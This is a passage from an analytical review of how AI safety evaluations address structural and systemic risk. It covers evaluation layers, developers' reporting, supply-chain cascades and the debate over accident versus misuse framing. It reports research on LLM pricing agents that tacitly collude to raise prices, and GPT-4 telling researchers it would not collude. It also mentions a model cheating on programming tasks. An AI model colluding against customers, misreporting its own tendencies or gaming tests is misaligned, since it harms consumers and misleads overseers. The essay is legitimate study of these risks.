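- staged releases and pilot studies, in which a developer gives a system to a limited group first and researchers watch what changes
- impact assessments after deployment
- forecasts and simulations

The layers don't have to be evaluated in order. Economists can estimate a new system's effects before its release from those of a comparable older technology, although the system's direct effects may stay unknown until people use it.

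Under the proposal, developers are mainly responsible for testing capabilities, companies that build applications for studying human interaction, and governments and other outside groups for assessing systemic impact. This makes some sense because governments hold public statistics and have a duty to think about the long term. But application companies often have exclusive access to records of how people use their products, which Weidinger and colleagues say puts them in a key position to study systemic impact. Governments and other outside groups therefore lack some of the best data for the work assigned to them.

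Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable. A developer can set its own pass mark for a cyber test, but it has no obvious authority to decide how much loss of public trust is acceptable for a country. Weidinger and colleagues want such thresholds to come from expert groups, democratic institutions or fair deliberation that includes the people affected.

### How many evaluations reach the systemic layer

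To find out how much of this work existed, Weidinger and colleagues collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a metric, or the use of a method such as red teaming or a user study. They included one only if the publication reported results for a generative AI system. They coded each evaluation by output type, area of harm and layer.

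*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary of the research on Google DeepMind's website, reported that 85.6% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human-interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic layer.

These figures show that systemic evaluation was rare, but they only roughly indicate how much researchers had neglected it. The list covered what one group at one company knew of, and the group did not claim it was complete. Counting evaluations also gives a small set of test questions the same weight as a study that took years, so systemic work would make up a small share even if researchers spent as much effort on it. ChatGPT had also been public for less than a year, which left little time to observe its effects on society.

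A follow-up by much of the same team dealt with the first of these weaknesses. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations for work published in English between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. They also traced citations and invited submissions through an online form. They found more than 200 evaluations, and again few dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. Such studies were more common for some harms, particularly socioeconomic and environmental harms and harms to people's autonomy.

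Even the capability tests were narrow. Of the 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic content, 23% measured bias by whether a model associated jobs with men or women. The best-known tests of this kind began as grammar tests of whether a program could work out whom a pronoun referred to. Developers later reused them to measure social bias, and researchers who wrote new tests for image generators copied the focus on gender and jobs. This focus owes more to habit than to any judgement about which harms matter most.

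Rauh and colleagues explain the shortage of wider evaluations similarly. AI researchers know and like automated benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Anyone can send questions to a commercial model through its public interface, but its training data and filters usually stay private. Developers also publicise capability results when they launch a model. To fill the gap, Rauh and colleagues recommend established methods such as long-term studies of users, fieldwork where people use AI, and economic and environmental impact assessments. They say that expanding the toolkit this way "does not require methodological innovation".

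This is the clearest statement of the view that neglect is the problem, and it is probably too optimistic. Weidinger and colleagues, who include most of the same people, had conceded that systemic impacts are often hard to assess because societies are complex and noisy. Their example was the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it. If an effect is small for each person and nobody understands how it works, researchers using sound methods may still miss it.

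Researchers have since done more work on the human-interaction layer. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) describes a small but growing set of studies that use simulated users or records of real conversations. Most safety evaluations still score single replies to researcher-written prompts, and those with human participants or longer conversations tend to assume a malicious user. Simulated users cost little, but Weidinger and colleagues had warned in 2023 that the technique was too new to support serious decisions.

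### What developers publish about social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger count that appeared in November 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published a version in 2026. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that came out after a model's release. Of the 248 later sources, outsiders alone produced 211, developers produced 17 about only their own models, and developers who tested their own models alongside other companies' produced 20.

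The researchers scored reporting on seven topics from 0 to 3. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the results. They adapted the criteria for environmental and financial costs, where a developer might report its hardware or energy use instead of a test score.

| Topic | Release reports with no evaluation | Average score of companies' release reports | Outside evaluations |
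|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

The last column counts results for each model separately, so one study can add several to the count. "Data and moderation labour" refers to the working conditions of people who label training data and screen harmful content, not to jobs that AI might replace.

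Reuel and colleagues report an average score of 0.77 for developers' own reporting and 2.64 for outsiders'. The developers' figure seems to include evaluations they published later, since companies' release reports averaged only 0.56. The scoring also favors the outsiders. A release report scored zero on every topic it left out, whereas an outside study was included because it evaluated at least one topic, and the topics it left out do not appear to have lowered the average.

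The zero in the table's last row shows a limit to what outsiders can do. They can question a model about race or religion without the developer's help, but they can't learn from its answers what the company paid the people who labelled its data. Outside estimates of energy use and cost also depend partly on what developers disclose. One interviewee said some companies that rent out computing power won't even reveal a data centre's postcode, which researchers would need to estimate its emissions.

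The study's best evidence of neglect is its scores for reporting on environmental costs. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on this topic, and those released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The earlier figure covers only four models, and a change in which developers were releasing models could explain part of the fall. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive releases from the same developer, so developers who had known how to report these costs then did so less. For privacy and labour, by contrast, Reuel and colleagues think a lack of reliable methods explains much of the missing reporting.

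They also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention partly because businesses worry that offensive output will damage their reputation. Some interviewees blamed practical obstacles instead, such as too few staff and the time it takes to design a new evaluation.

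These interviews bear more directly on structural risk than the scores do. If a company that publishes its emissions attracts criticism that rivals avoid by not publishing theirs, each company has a reason not to publish, even if all of them would accept a rule that applied to everyone. Askell and colleagues described this kind of collective action problem in 2019. Ten interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, and the interviewees described pressure on what companies report, which may differ from pressure on how safely they build.

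The scores leave out effects on society. Reuel and colleagues took their seven topics from *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman, who is also the last author of the new study, and her colleagues. The 2023 paper distinguishes a base level from a level of people and society. The base level covers properties of a model that an evaluator can examine without knowing how anyone will use it. The level of people and society covers effects on trust, inequality, the concentration of authority, work and the natural environment. A test for stereotypes in a model's answers belongs to the base level, but a study of whether those stereotypes lead to systematic discrimination belongs to the level of people and society.

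Reuel and colleagues counted only the base level because developers control it and can often assess it before release. That is sensible for a study of what developers report, but it means the largest count of "social impact" evaluations cannot show whether the 5.3% share for systemic impact has since risen. The count does show that developers often say nothing even about matters they are well placed to report. It includes no models from 2026 because the researchers finished collecting reports in October 2025.

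### Following harm through a supply chain

A person who uses an AI product rarely deals with a model alone. One company may supply the model, a second may host it, and a third may add instructions, filters and a database. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, want auditors to examine how these components affect one another. They use the term "cascade" for the process where each component's output changes what the next one does and the effects build up along the chain.

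They give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that a company offers its staff for mental health support. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's classifier takes all this as input and labels the employee as in crisis. A language model receives a crisis plan and writes a suitable reply, and the system files a formal report, which turns a passing complaint into an official mental health case. Someone who tested only the language model would find that it had responded well to the crisis described to it.

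Neumann and Singh distinguish two ways of looking at such a case. The first traces the components and what each does to the data. A component may add information, change how the model behaves, bring in a user's history, remove content or alter its presentation, and these changes can reinforce or cancel one another. The second traces the people and companies that control the components, which helps an auditor decide who should repair the fault and compensate those harmed.

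An auditor faces several obstacles. The components' effects can blend so thoroughly that nobody can attribute the result to one of them. Each company usually sees only the part it runs, and access to the model's internals doesn't reveal what other companies have built around it. The chain can also change from one request to the next, as when the classifier's output determines which component runs next. AI agents that choose their own tools will probably make this harder. Neumann and Singh propose their audits as an addition to model tests, and their paper argues for the audits without trying them on a working system.

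The cascade in the chatbot example would not count as structural under the 2025 definition, because a stricter classifier or a person who checked each report before the system filed it would probably have prevented the harm. It looks like a structural problem because a cascade can cause harm even if every component passes its own test.

The audit also doesn't address the structural question, because an auditor of a supply chain follows data and instructions from one component to the next, not incentives. Even a complete record of the chatbot's steps would not explain why the employer wanted automatic reports. The employer might have feared a lawsuit, or its insurer might have offered a discount to firms that monitor stress. The record also wouldn't show whether employees had learned to hide their problems because an honest message could end up in a personnel file. That change in behaviour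 might be the system's most serious effect, but it would appear in the audit only as a fall in the number of crises. In the nuclear scenario from 2019, no supply chain links the two frightened governments.

Supply-chain audits could still help people who study structural risk. Once investigators know which company controls a component, they know whose incentives to examine. A map of many supply chains could also show that hundreds of products depend on the same model, in which case one company's decision to cut costs could affect all of them.

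Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, extend the argument from products to the organisations that use them. They worry that AI can weaken people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. A company may keep a human reviewer but give that person too little time, evidence or authority to overrule the machine. Reviewers may also come to trust a system too much because it usually works well. Uber's operators were in a similar position. The essay synthesises existing research and offers no new measurements, but some of what it describes looks measurable. An evaluator could insert known errors into a reviewer's workload and count how many the reviewer caught. To find a structural cause, the evaluator would also have to learn why the reviewer had so little time, and whether the company could have allowed more without losing business to its competitors.

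### Large harms without structural causes

The main objection to the wider view is that many systemic-impact evaluations record large-scale harm without identifying its cause. An effect can be systemic because of where it appears without being structural, which depends on how it came about. Suppose that a popular chatbot gives millions of people the same wrong medical advice. The effect on public health could be large enough to appear in national statistics, but it would still be an accident, because the cause would be a fault in one system and the developer could end the harm by correcting it.

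Weidinger and colleagues' examples show the difficulty. They suggest studying how much water data centres take from local sources. A researcher could measure this accurately without knowing whether one company had chosen a bad site or a race to build had pushed every company towards whichever site was ready soonest. Persuading one company to move would solve the problem only in the first case. Similarly, a survey might show the same fall in public trust whether the cause was propaganda, chatbot errors, or newspapers replacing reporters with AI because their rivals had done so.

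An evaluation that records only harm can also miss structural risk. In the nuclear scenario, fear of a rival's AI raises the chance of war for years before any war happens, and a count of deaths or damage during those years would not show the added risk.

The objection doesn't apply to everything at the systemic layer. Weidinger and colleagues include the risk that writing and research become more uniform as more people rely on the same few AI systems. Each person may have a good reason to use the best system available, and no one could preserve variety by giving it up alone. A study that found this loss of variety and traced it to these individually sensible choices would have found a structural harm under the 2025 definition.

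Researchers could use some of the recommended methods to identify causes. Suppose a developer releases a news-writing tool to a few newspapers first. An ordinary pilot study would compare those newspapers with others that don't have the tool. Researchers studying structural effects would check whether the newspapers without it dismissed fact-checkers or published faster because a competitor had gained an advantage. Experimenters normally treat such spillover as a nuisance because it spoils the comparison group, but here it would be the main result. Researchers could also compare towns where newspapers compete fiercely with towns that have only one, which would vary the incentives while keeping the AI system the same.

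The three-layer framework allows for such studies but does not require them. A survey that recorded a fall in trust would count as a systemic-impact evaluation even if it did not explain the fall, so the systemic share could rise well above 5.3% without researchers learning much more about structural risk. The comparisons would also work better for newspapers, clinics and schools, which number in the thousands and face different degrees of competition. They would be harder to make for nuclear powers and developers of the most capable models, because there are only a few of each and researchers cannot choose which rivals they face.

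## The view that structural risk is not a separate category

Some writers reject the assumption that structural risk is a separate kind of risk that could have its own tests, as misuse and accidents do. People who think that tests cannot show structural risk make this assumption, and so do people who think that researchers have neglected it. The writers who reject the assumption argue either that structure is a way of analysing any harm, or that safety is never a property of a model alone, in which case tests for misuse and accidents have the same gap.

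### Structure as a perspective

Speakers on AI policy often list structural risk third, after accidents and misuse. In the talk *How could AI governance go wrong?*, for example, a speaker from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk illustrated accidents with paper clips, misuse with "very bad men" and structural risk with nuclear war.

Sam Clarke wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) with Jess Whittlestone for the Effective Altruism Forum because people were using the term for different ideas. The post defines structural causes as incentives that make harmful actions more likely. Accidents and crimes can also have such causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking instead how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it compared with other remedies.

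If structural risk is not a separate category, evaluators would add structural questions to the results they already have instead of building a separate test. Suppose a propensity evaluation finds that a model cheats on programming tasks. The developer can retrain the model and test it again. Evaluators would also ask whether staff had noticed the cheating earlier, and whether a competitor's launch date had discouraged them from fixing it. The answers would come from interviews and internal records and would be hard to turn into a score.

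Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, partly supports this view. It describes its four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) as "not a categorization", because one scenario can belong to several areas. It suggests handling mixed cases mainly with the remedies for each area involved, but structural risks are outside its scope. If a company rushes out a model with weak safeguards to match a rival, and a criminal exploits that weakness, the paper offers technical remedies for the criminal's misuse but none aimed at the rush.

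Clarke went further in a later comment under the post, writing that sorting risks this way mostly adds an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three. One could call a harm structural when incentives are "mostly" the cause, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

That doubt applies equally to "misuse" and "accident", and developers have built tests under those labels anyway, so vague boundaries can't explain why the structural test is missing. It may matter more whether people agree on a typical case. *The AI risk repository* (2024) codes whether published work attributes each risk to a human or an AI, and whether it describes the harm as intentional. In 68% of the entries on disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, a human causes the harm intentionally. For risks from several AI systems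 interacting, no combination of cause and intent covers more than 32% of entries. These figures describe what people have written rather than what causes harm, and interacting AI systems are only one part of structural risk. Still, testers of structural risk have no starting point as definite as the shared picture of an attacker that misuse testers can use.

### Whether "accident" hides negligence

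Sorting harms by cause also affects whom people blame for them. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that these two labels distort discussion of existential risks, such as human extinction. He thought "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, when some of the people building the technology almost certainly knew about the danger. "Misuse" suggests that someone wanted the disaster, but in his view almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some extra risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves.

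Rohin Shah, later the first author of the 2025 Google DeepMind paper, replied that the words had the opposite connotations for him. He said that "accident" invites blame when a product fails. For example, people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents, and they blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to him more like a claim that no particular person or company was at fault.

Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical case against "structural", but he still thought the word often described reality better. If people hear only about accidents, they may expect developers to solve the problem by being more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

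Both men can be right about Boeing. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of what past disasters can teach AI developers, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new aircraft subsystem. Boeing can deserve blame for giving in to that pressure even if the next manufacturer faces it too.

Krueger also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. He recommended Clarke's post as a primer, although the post rejects claims about proportions like this one. His claim makes sense on Clarke's terms if it means that incentives are an important cause in most of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

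Clarke and Krueger both pointed to finer distinctions in law. A person may intend a harm, know it will follow as a side effect, know it might follow (recklessness), or fail to see a chance of it that they should have seen (negligence). The harm is an accident only when nobody could have expected them to know. Rob Bensinger, who commented on Krueger's post, doubted that a label such as "recklessness risk" would help, because researchers who don't feel reckless will assume it refers to somebody else.

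To place a harm on this scale, an investigator has to find out what people knew, and a test of the finished model can't reveal that. But a developer that sees a bad test result and releases the model anyway can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The scale therefore gives a company under pressure a reason not to run the test, unless the law treats a failure to test as negligence.

### Sorting harms by who is accountable

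*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms to society by accountability. The classification uses a series of questions about the people who created the AI, and the first "no" determines the type of harm. The series is modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every possible failure.

| Question about the AI's creators | Type if the answer is no | Example |
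|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the market |
| Did they expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | An advice chatbot spreads far beyond its test group, and many users quit their jobs |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that users rely on it more when it makes them anxious |
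| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable product after employees warn that it may be harming users |
| Were they acting mainly for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | A criminal fits delivery drones with explosives |

If every answer is yes, the harm belongs to a sixth type, state weaponisation.

Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for diffusion of responsibility. They give a real example, the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from several companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. They also imagine companies that automate because slower competitors fail, until the automated companies trade mainly with one another and people cannot agree on when to stop them.

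The questions cover every possible case and suggest whom to investigate, but they misclassify some structural risks because they concern only the AI's creators. A developer that sees the danger in a race and carries on counts as wilfully indifferent, even if it would gladly accept a rule that slowed everyone down. The nuclear scenario from 2019 could be classified as "worse than expected", "wilful indifference" or "state weaponisation", depending on what the builders of the submarine-tracking system expected and intended. The questions leave out the government that panics and fires first.

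Critch and Russell conclude in *TASRA* that audits of individual companies will not be enough to address harms for which no group is accountable. They want one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms interact across the world, and a new technical discipline to analyse the social setting in which algorithms operate. They cite food regulation as a precedent. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health even though no single meal has a noticeable effect, and regulators now prevent this by testing food.

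Inspectors can test one food at a time for lead because scientists already know how lead builds up and what it does. If researchers learned how some property of a model contributed to a slow social harm, testing individual models for that property could become useful too.

### Harms that involve no malice or incompetence

Clarke and Whittlestone's post says that structural risks need not be separate from misuse and accidents, but some of its examples are. It divides eight examples into AI risks with structural causes and "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, in which AI need not be the immediate cause of harm. In four of the eight, somebody is malicious or incompetent:

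- the Uber crash
- the spread of models that other people use for misinformation
- misinformation that weakens society's response to a crisis
- faster progress in dangerous technologies that bad actors then obtain

The other four examples need neither malice nor incompetence. Weaker second-strike forces, lost privacy and monopoly come from the 2019 article. In the fourth, competitors give AI systems more and more control because they would otherwise fall behind. The privacy example is doubtful, since a government that builds a surveillance system to watch its critics is acting with malice.

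Steven Byrnes gave a clearer example in his exchange with Krueger. Two countries at war each tell an advanced AI to win. Each AI does what its generals want, and between them the two AIs kill everyone. Byrnes said this was neither an accident nor misuse.

Krueger answered that the designers would not have intended that outcome, so the line between intended and unintended behaviour is less clear than it looks. If "accident" means any outcome that nobody wanted, the war is an accident, and so are many other structural harms. But under that definition, an accident need not involve a fault in the AI that a tester could look for. If "accident" means only that the AI behaves in ways its designers did not intend, Byrnes's case is still neither misuse nor an accident.

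These leftover cases are the hardest to test for. When causes are mixed, a model-level test can still catch the part that lies in the model, and a stronger safeguard against misinformation helps regardless of why the developer hurried. But in Byrnes's war, a propensity evaluation might find both AIs perfectly obedient.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities and dispositions mostly test systems in isolation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends that they take other agents into account. Testing the two military AIs against each other might reveal the danger, but only for the orders and opponents the testers thought to include.

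### Why a model cannot recognise a phishing email

The argument about context starts with misuse, where model-level tests are supposed to work well. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, consider phishing emails, which trick people into following a harmful link or opening a harmful file. The text may only remind an employee of an urgent deadline and ask them to click a link. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. Since the text can look like an ordinary work email, a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too.

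Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are about general biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering work.

They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included nonconsensual intimate images too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether anyone consented.

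Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they do not discuss structural risk, but the argument bears on it. Shevlane and colleagues excluded structural risk because it depends so heavily on factors outside the model. If misuse also depends on such factors, then testing a model for misuse has the same defect as testing it for structural risk, and structural risk differs only in depending on those factors more.

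Long before anyone tested chatbots, safety engineers argued that an object's safety depends on the setting in which it is used. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor and a pioneer of system safety, gives the example of a gun, which is safe enough to fire in an empty desert but not in a crowded shopping centre, although it works equally well in both places.

According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the new subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. But the airliner's version differed in key ways that pilots did not know about.

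Kroll and colleagues say AI developers make a similar mistake when they rely on benchmark scores for fairness, safety or alignment. Good scores are necessary for responsible design, but they describe a component and do not establish that the whole system is safe.

One example is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers measured how ill each patient was by the cost of their healthcare. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It could have made the same mistake even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

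### Why capability tests still inform decisions

Even if safety always depends on context, a capability score can settle some of a developer's decisions, because a harm may require an ability that a model lacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the term "inability" case for a structured argument that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. The worst-case rule that Shevlane and colleagues proposed for misuse relies on the same reasoning. An inability argument fails for phishing because language models can already write persuasive emails.

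A developer can conclude much less from a high score than from a low one, because it then has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Red teaming can measure how hard the safeguards are to get past, but according to the Google DeepMind paper, researchers still need to work out how this relates to overall risk. OpenAI cannot argue that the model it gave its highest cyber rating is incapable of causing cyber harm, so it has to decide who gets access. As models improve, developers will face more such decisions.

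Narayanan and Kapoor think red teaming is still useful as an early warning of what attackers can now do. They want testers to find out, for example, whether AI can carry out a whole attack, from studying a victim's social media to stealing data and hiding the traces. Defenders could then improve email scanners and other protections outside the model.

They would also compare each model with what attackers can already do using older models and other tools. In early 2024, they reported that openly available models added little risk when used to detect software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to create intimate images without consent. The finding about software flaws may be out of date, because OpenAI's researchers have since used a newer model to find flaws in Firefox.

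Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead this work because developers have a reason to avoid it. A company that finds a dangerous use it cannot prevent must admit that it is knowingly releasing a model with that use, so it is better off not finding out. This incentive helps explain a weakness in misuse testing, which supports Clarke's view that structural causes can underlie any kind of risk.

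*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to the essay, objects to any blanket rule, arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. This modest claim fits the evidence better than the essay's title does.

Inability arguments also work for some structural risks. If no AI system can do a bookkeeper's job, competition gives companies little reason to replace their bookkeepers with AI, though some might try if they believed exaggerated claims. To that extent, structural risk differs from misuse only in degree. But a capability test can't provide the same reassurance when competition affects developers before a model is finished, as when they drop precautions to stay ahead of a rival.

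### Hazards and incentives in system safety

System safety also suggests that evaluators could measure hazards as well as models. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes Leveson's definition of system safety, which begins with "the management of hazards". A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm but has not yet done so.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components in the most critical classes, and that at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with problems engineers had not fully resolved.

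An inspector could have counted those waivers without waiting for a disaster. A regulator could likewise count the safety checks that an AI developer skipped or shortened before each release, and see whether the number rose when a competitor launched a product. This would give some evidence of pressure on safety before any harm occurred. The count would depend on honest records, and a developer that knew about it might plan fewer checks.

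System safety treats incentives as part of the system. Dulac and colleagues describe how NASA needed frequent flights to justify the shuttle's budget, and how those flights left less time for maintenance and testing. Before the Columbia accident, shuttle employees received screensavers that counted down to a launch for the International Space Station, while managers told them that safety came first. In such an organisation, every employee can work reliably and still make the system more dangerous, because their work serves the schedule. Kroll and colleagues define the system even more broadly, including institutional incentives and "political-economic forces" among the parts of an AI system.

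If the system's boundaries are drawn widely enough, safety engineering can treat structural risk like any other hazard. The approach works best where somebody has authority over the whole system. NASA's managers could have dropped the countdown. Air traffic authorities divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Nobody has that authority over AI developers in different countries or over two nuclear powers. An analyst could map the hazards between them, but each party decides what outsiders may inspect. Redesigning the system would also require the parties' agreement, whereas a company worried about phishing can install a better email scanner without asking its competitors.

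## Whether structural pressures show up in the behaviour of tested models

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described pressures on people, so an experiment on AI models may not be able to detect any of them. On the strict view, it could not. People who attribute the lack of a test to neglect expect that the right experiment would detect at least part of the risk. Clarke's position suggests the more modest aim of measuring how much incentives add to a familiar harm such as deception.

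Researchers have run at least three kinds of experiment relevant to whether structural pressures show up in models' behaviour. They have had AI agents set prices in competition with one another, trained models to win over an audience, and had models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

Most of this work consists of population experiments, which run several AI agents together, or put them in competition, and measure the joint result. A model-level test scores one model, for example on how often it cheats, but a joint result depends on all the agents. In a market, each seller's price depends on what the others charge, so replacing one agent may change the market price even if the remaining agents are the same. Population experiments still share some of the practical advantages of a model-level test, because researchers can repeat and score them in a laboratory.

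### Competitive and monopoly prices

The pricing experiments compare the agents' prices with two benchmarks. When two companies sell similar products, the competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, at which neither company can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both products would charge to maximise total profit.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a standard demand formula in which customers compare two companies' prices and may also buy nothing. With the paper's parameters, each company makes a profit of 22.29 per period at the competitive price of about 1.47, and 33.75 at the monopoly price of about 1.92.

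Both companies would prefer that they both charge 1.92, but neither can rely on the other to do so. According to the formula, a company that drops its price to about 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41, and the rival's profit falls to about 20. In a single round, this incentive to undercut lowers prices to 1.47. Over many rounds, each company may avoid undercutting because it expects the other to retaliate. Prices can then stay high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

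### Pricing agents with no instruction to collude

Economists knew that simple programs could learn to set high prices by trial and error, but those programs needed long and costly training. Fish and colleagues tested whether off-the-shelf language models would do the same. In their main experiment, two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 each set prices for one company over 300 periods. Each agent received both companies' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period.

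Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, include the demand formula or reveal that the competitor was also a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated the importance of profit, and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Neither version asked for high prices, but prices ended above the competitive level with both. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the version that mentioned undercutting, and were typically much higher with the other, sometimes even above the monopoly price.

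To look for the cause of the price rise, the researchers went back to early points in the completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affected prices, and the agents were partly avoiding retaliation. But the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the two benchmarks, so one such sentence explains only a little of the rise.

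These results come from a model that OpenAI released in 2023. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-only instructions, and the average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level. They also report that their 2025 follow-up study found the tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google. The finding was evidently not specific to GPT-4, though the same team produced all of this evidence. In a separate experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided up the market.

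Fish and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether using it to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not. A cautious merchant might ask the same question, in effect a very crude propensity evaluation, and feel reassured. If competing merchants all did this and then used similar agents, customers could pay more even though every merchant had acted in good faith.

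That outcome closely resembles structural risk as the 2019 article describes it. Whether it meets the stricter 2025 definition depends on whether changing one system would have prevented it. When Fish and colleagues gave only one of the two agents the instructions about undercutting, both still priced above the competitive level. Other researchers have since found single changes with much larger effects.

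### When high prices break down

Real competitors rarely use identical agents with identical goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told some agents to maximise long-term profit ("patient" agents) and others to care about immediate profit ("short-sighted" agents). They also varied how much each agent could see of its competitors' past prices, and paired some agents with Q-learning, an older kind of program that learns by trial and error.

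| Sellers in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
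| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile under the variety typical of real markets, and most of their results support this. A difference in patience between sellers cut the price rise by more than half, and adding a fifth seller almost removed it. However, a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one followed. Three similar sellers also harmed customers even more than two did.

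Before the market experiments, the researchers checked that the agents could find the most profitable price without a competitor, and the agents came within 5% of the right answers. That check resembles a model-level test of capability, but a regulator could not use its result to predict whether prices will rise by 36% or 3%, since the agents in the three-seller and five-seller markets had the same abilities and the same goal.

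How a seller connects a model to a market also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheaper seller, so the competitive price is close to cost. Older pricing programs usually ended up near that price, although this could take millions of periods. One well-known program, however, kept prices near the maximum when it faced a copy of itself.

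Two language-model agents could keep prices well above cost when each received the full recent history, including its rival's prices, and named one price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level in another arrangement, where each agent received only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, gave a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices.

When Bichler and colleagues mixed arrangements, a third pattern sometimes appeared. One agent kept its price high, and the other regularly undercut it to win customers while still charging well above cost. Because neither settled on a fixed price, an inspector who looked at a single period might have mistaken this for healthy competition. The researchers advise competition authorities to audit more than the model and its prompt.

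This is good evidence for part of the strict view. A regulator could certify a model and still not know what prices to expect, because prices depend on how many sellers there are, what their owners want and what information they share. But the same experiments count against the broader claim that laboratory work on models can't reveal structural effects at all. The researchers changed two features of the market's structure, the number of sellers and their access to information, and measured how the price responded.

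### Incentives for the people who choose the agents

In the pricing experiments, the agents take the place of the human decision-makers in the 2019 article, and a formula sets each agent's payoff. The experiments show how agents behave in a market with given incentives, but not whether a shop owner would feel forced to use such an agent because a competitor had one.

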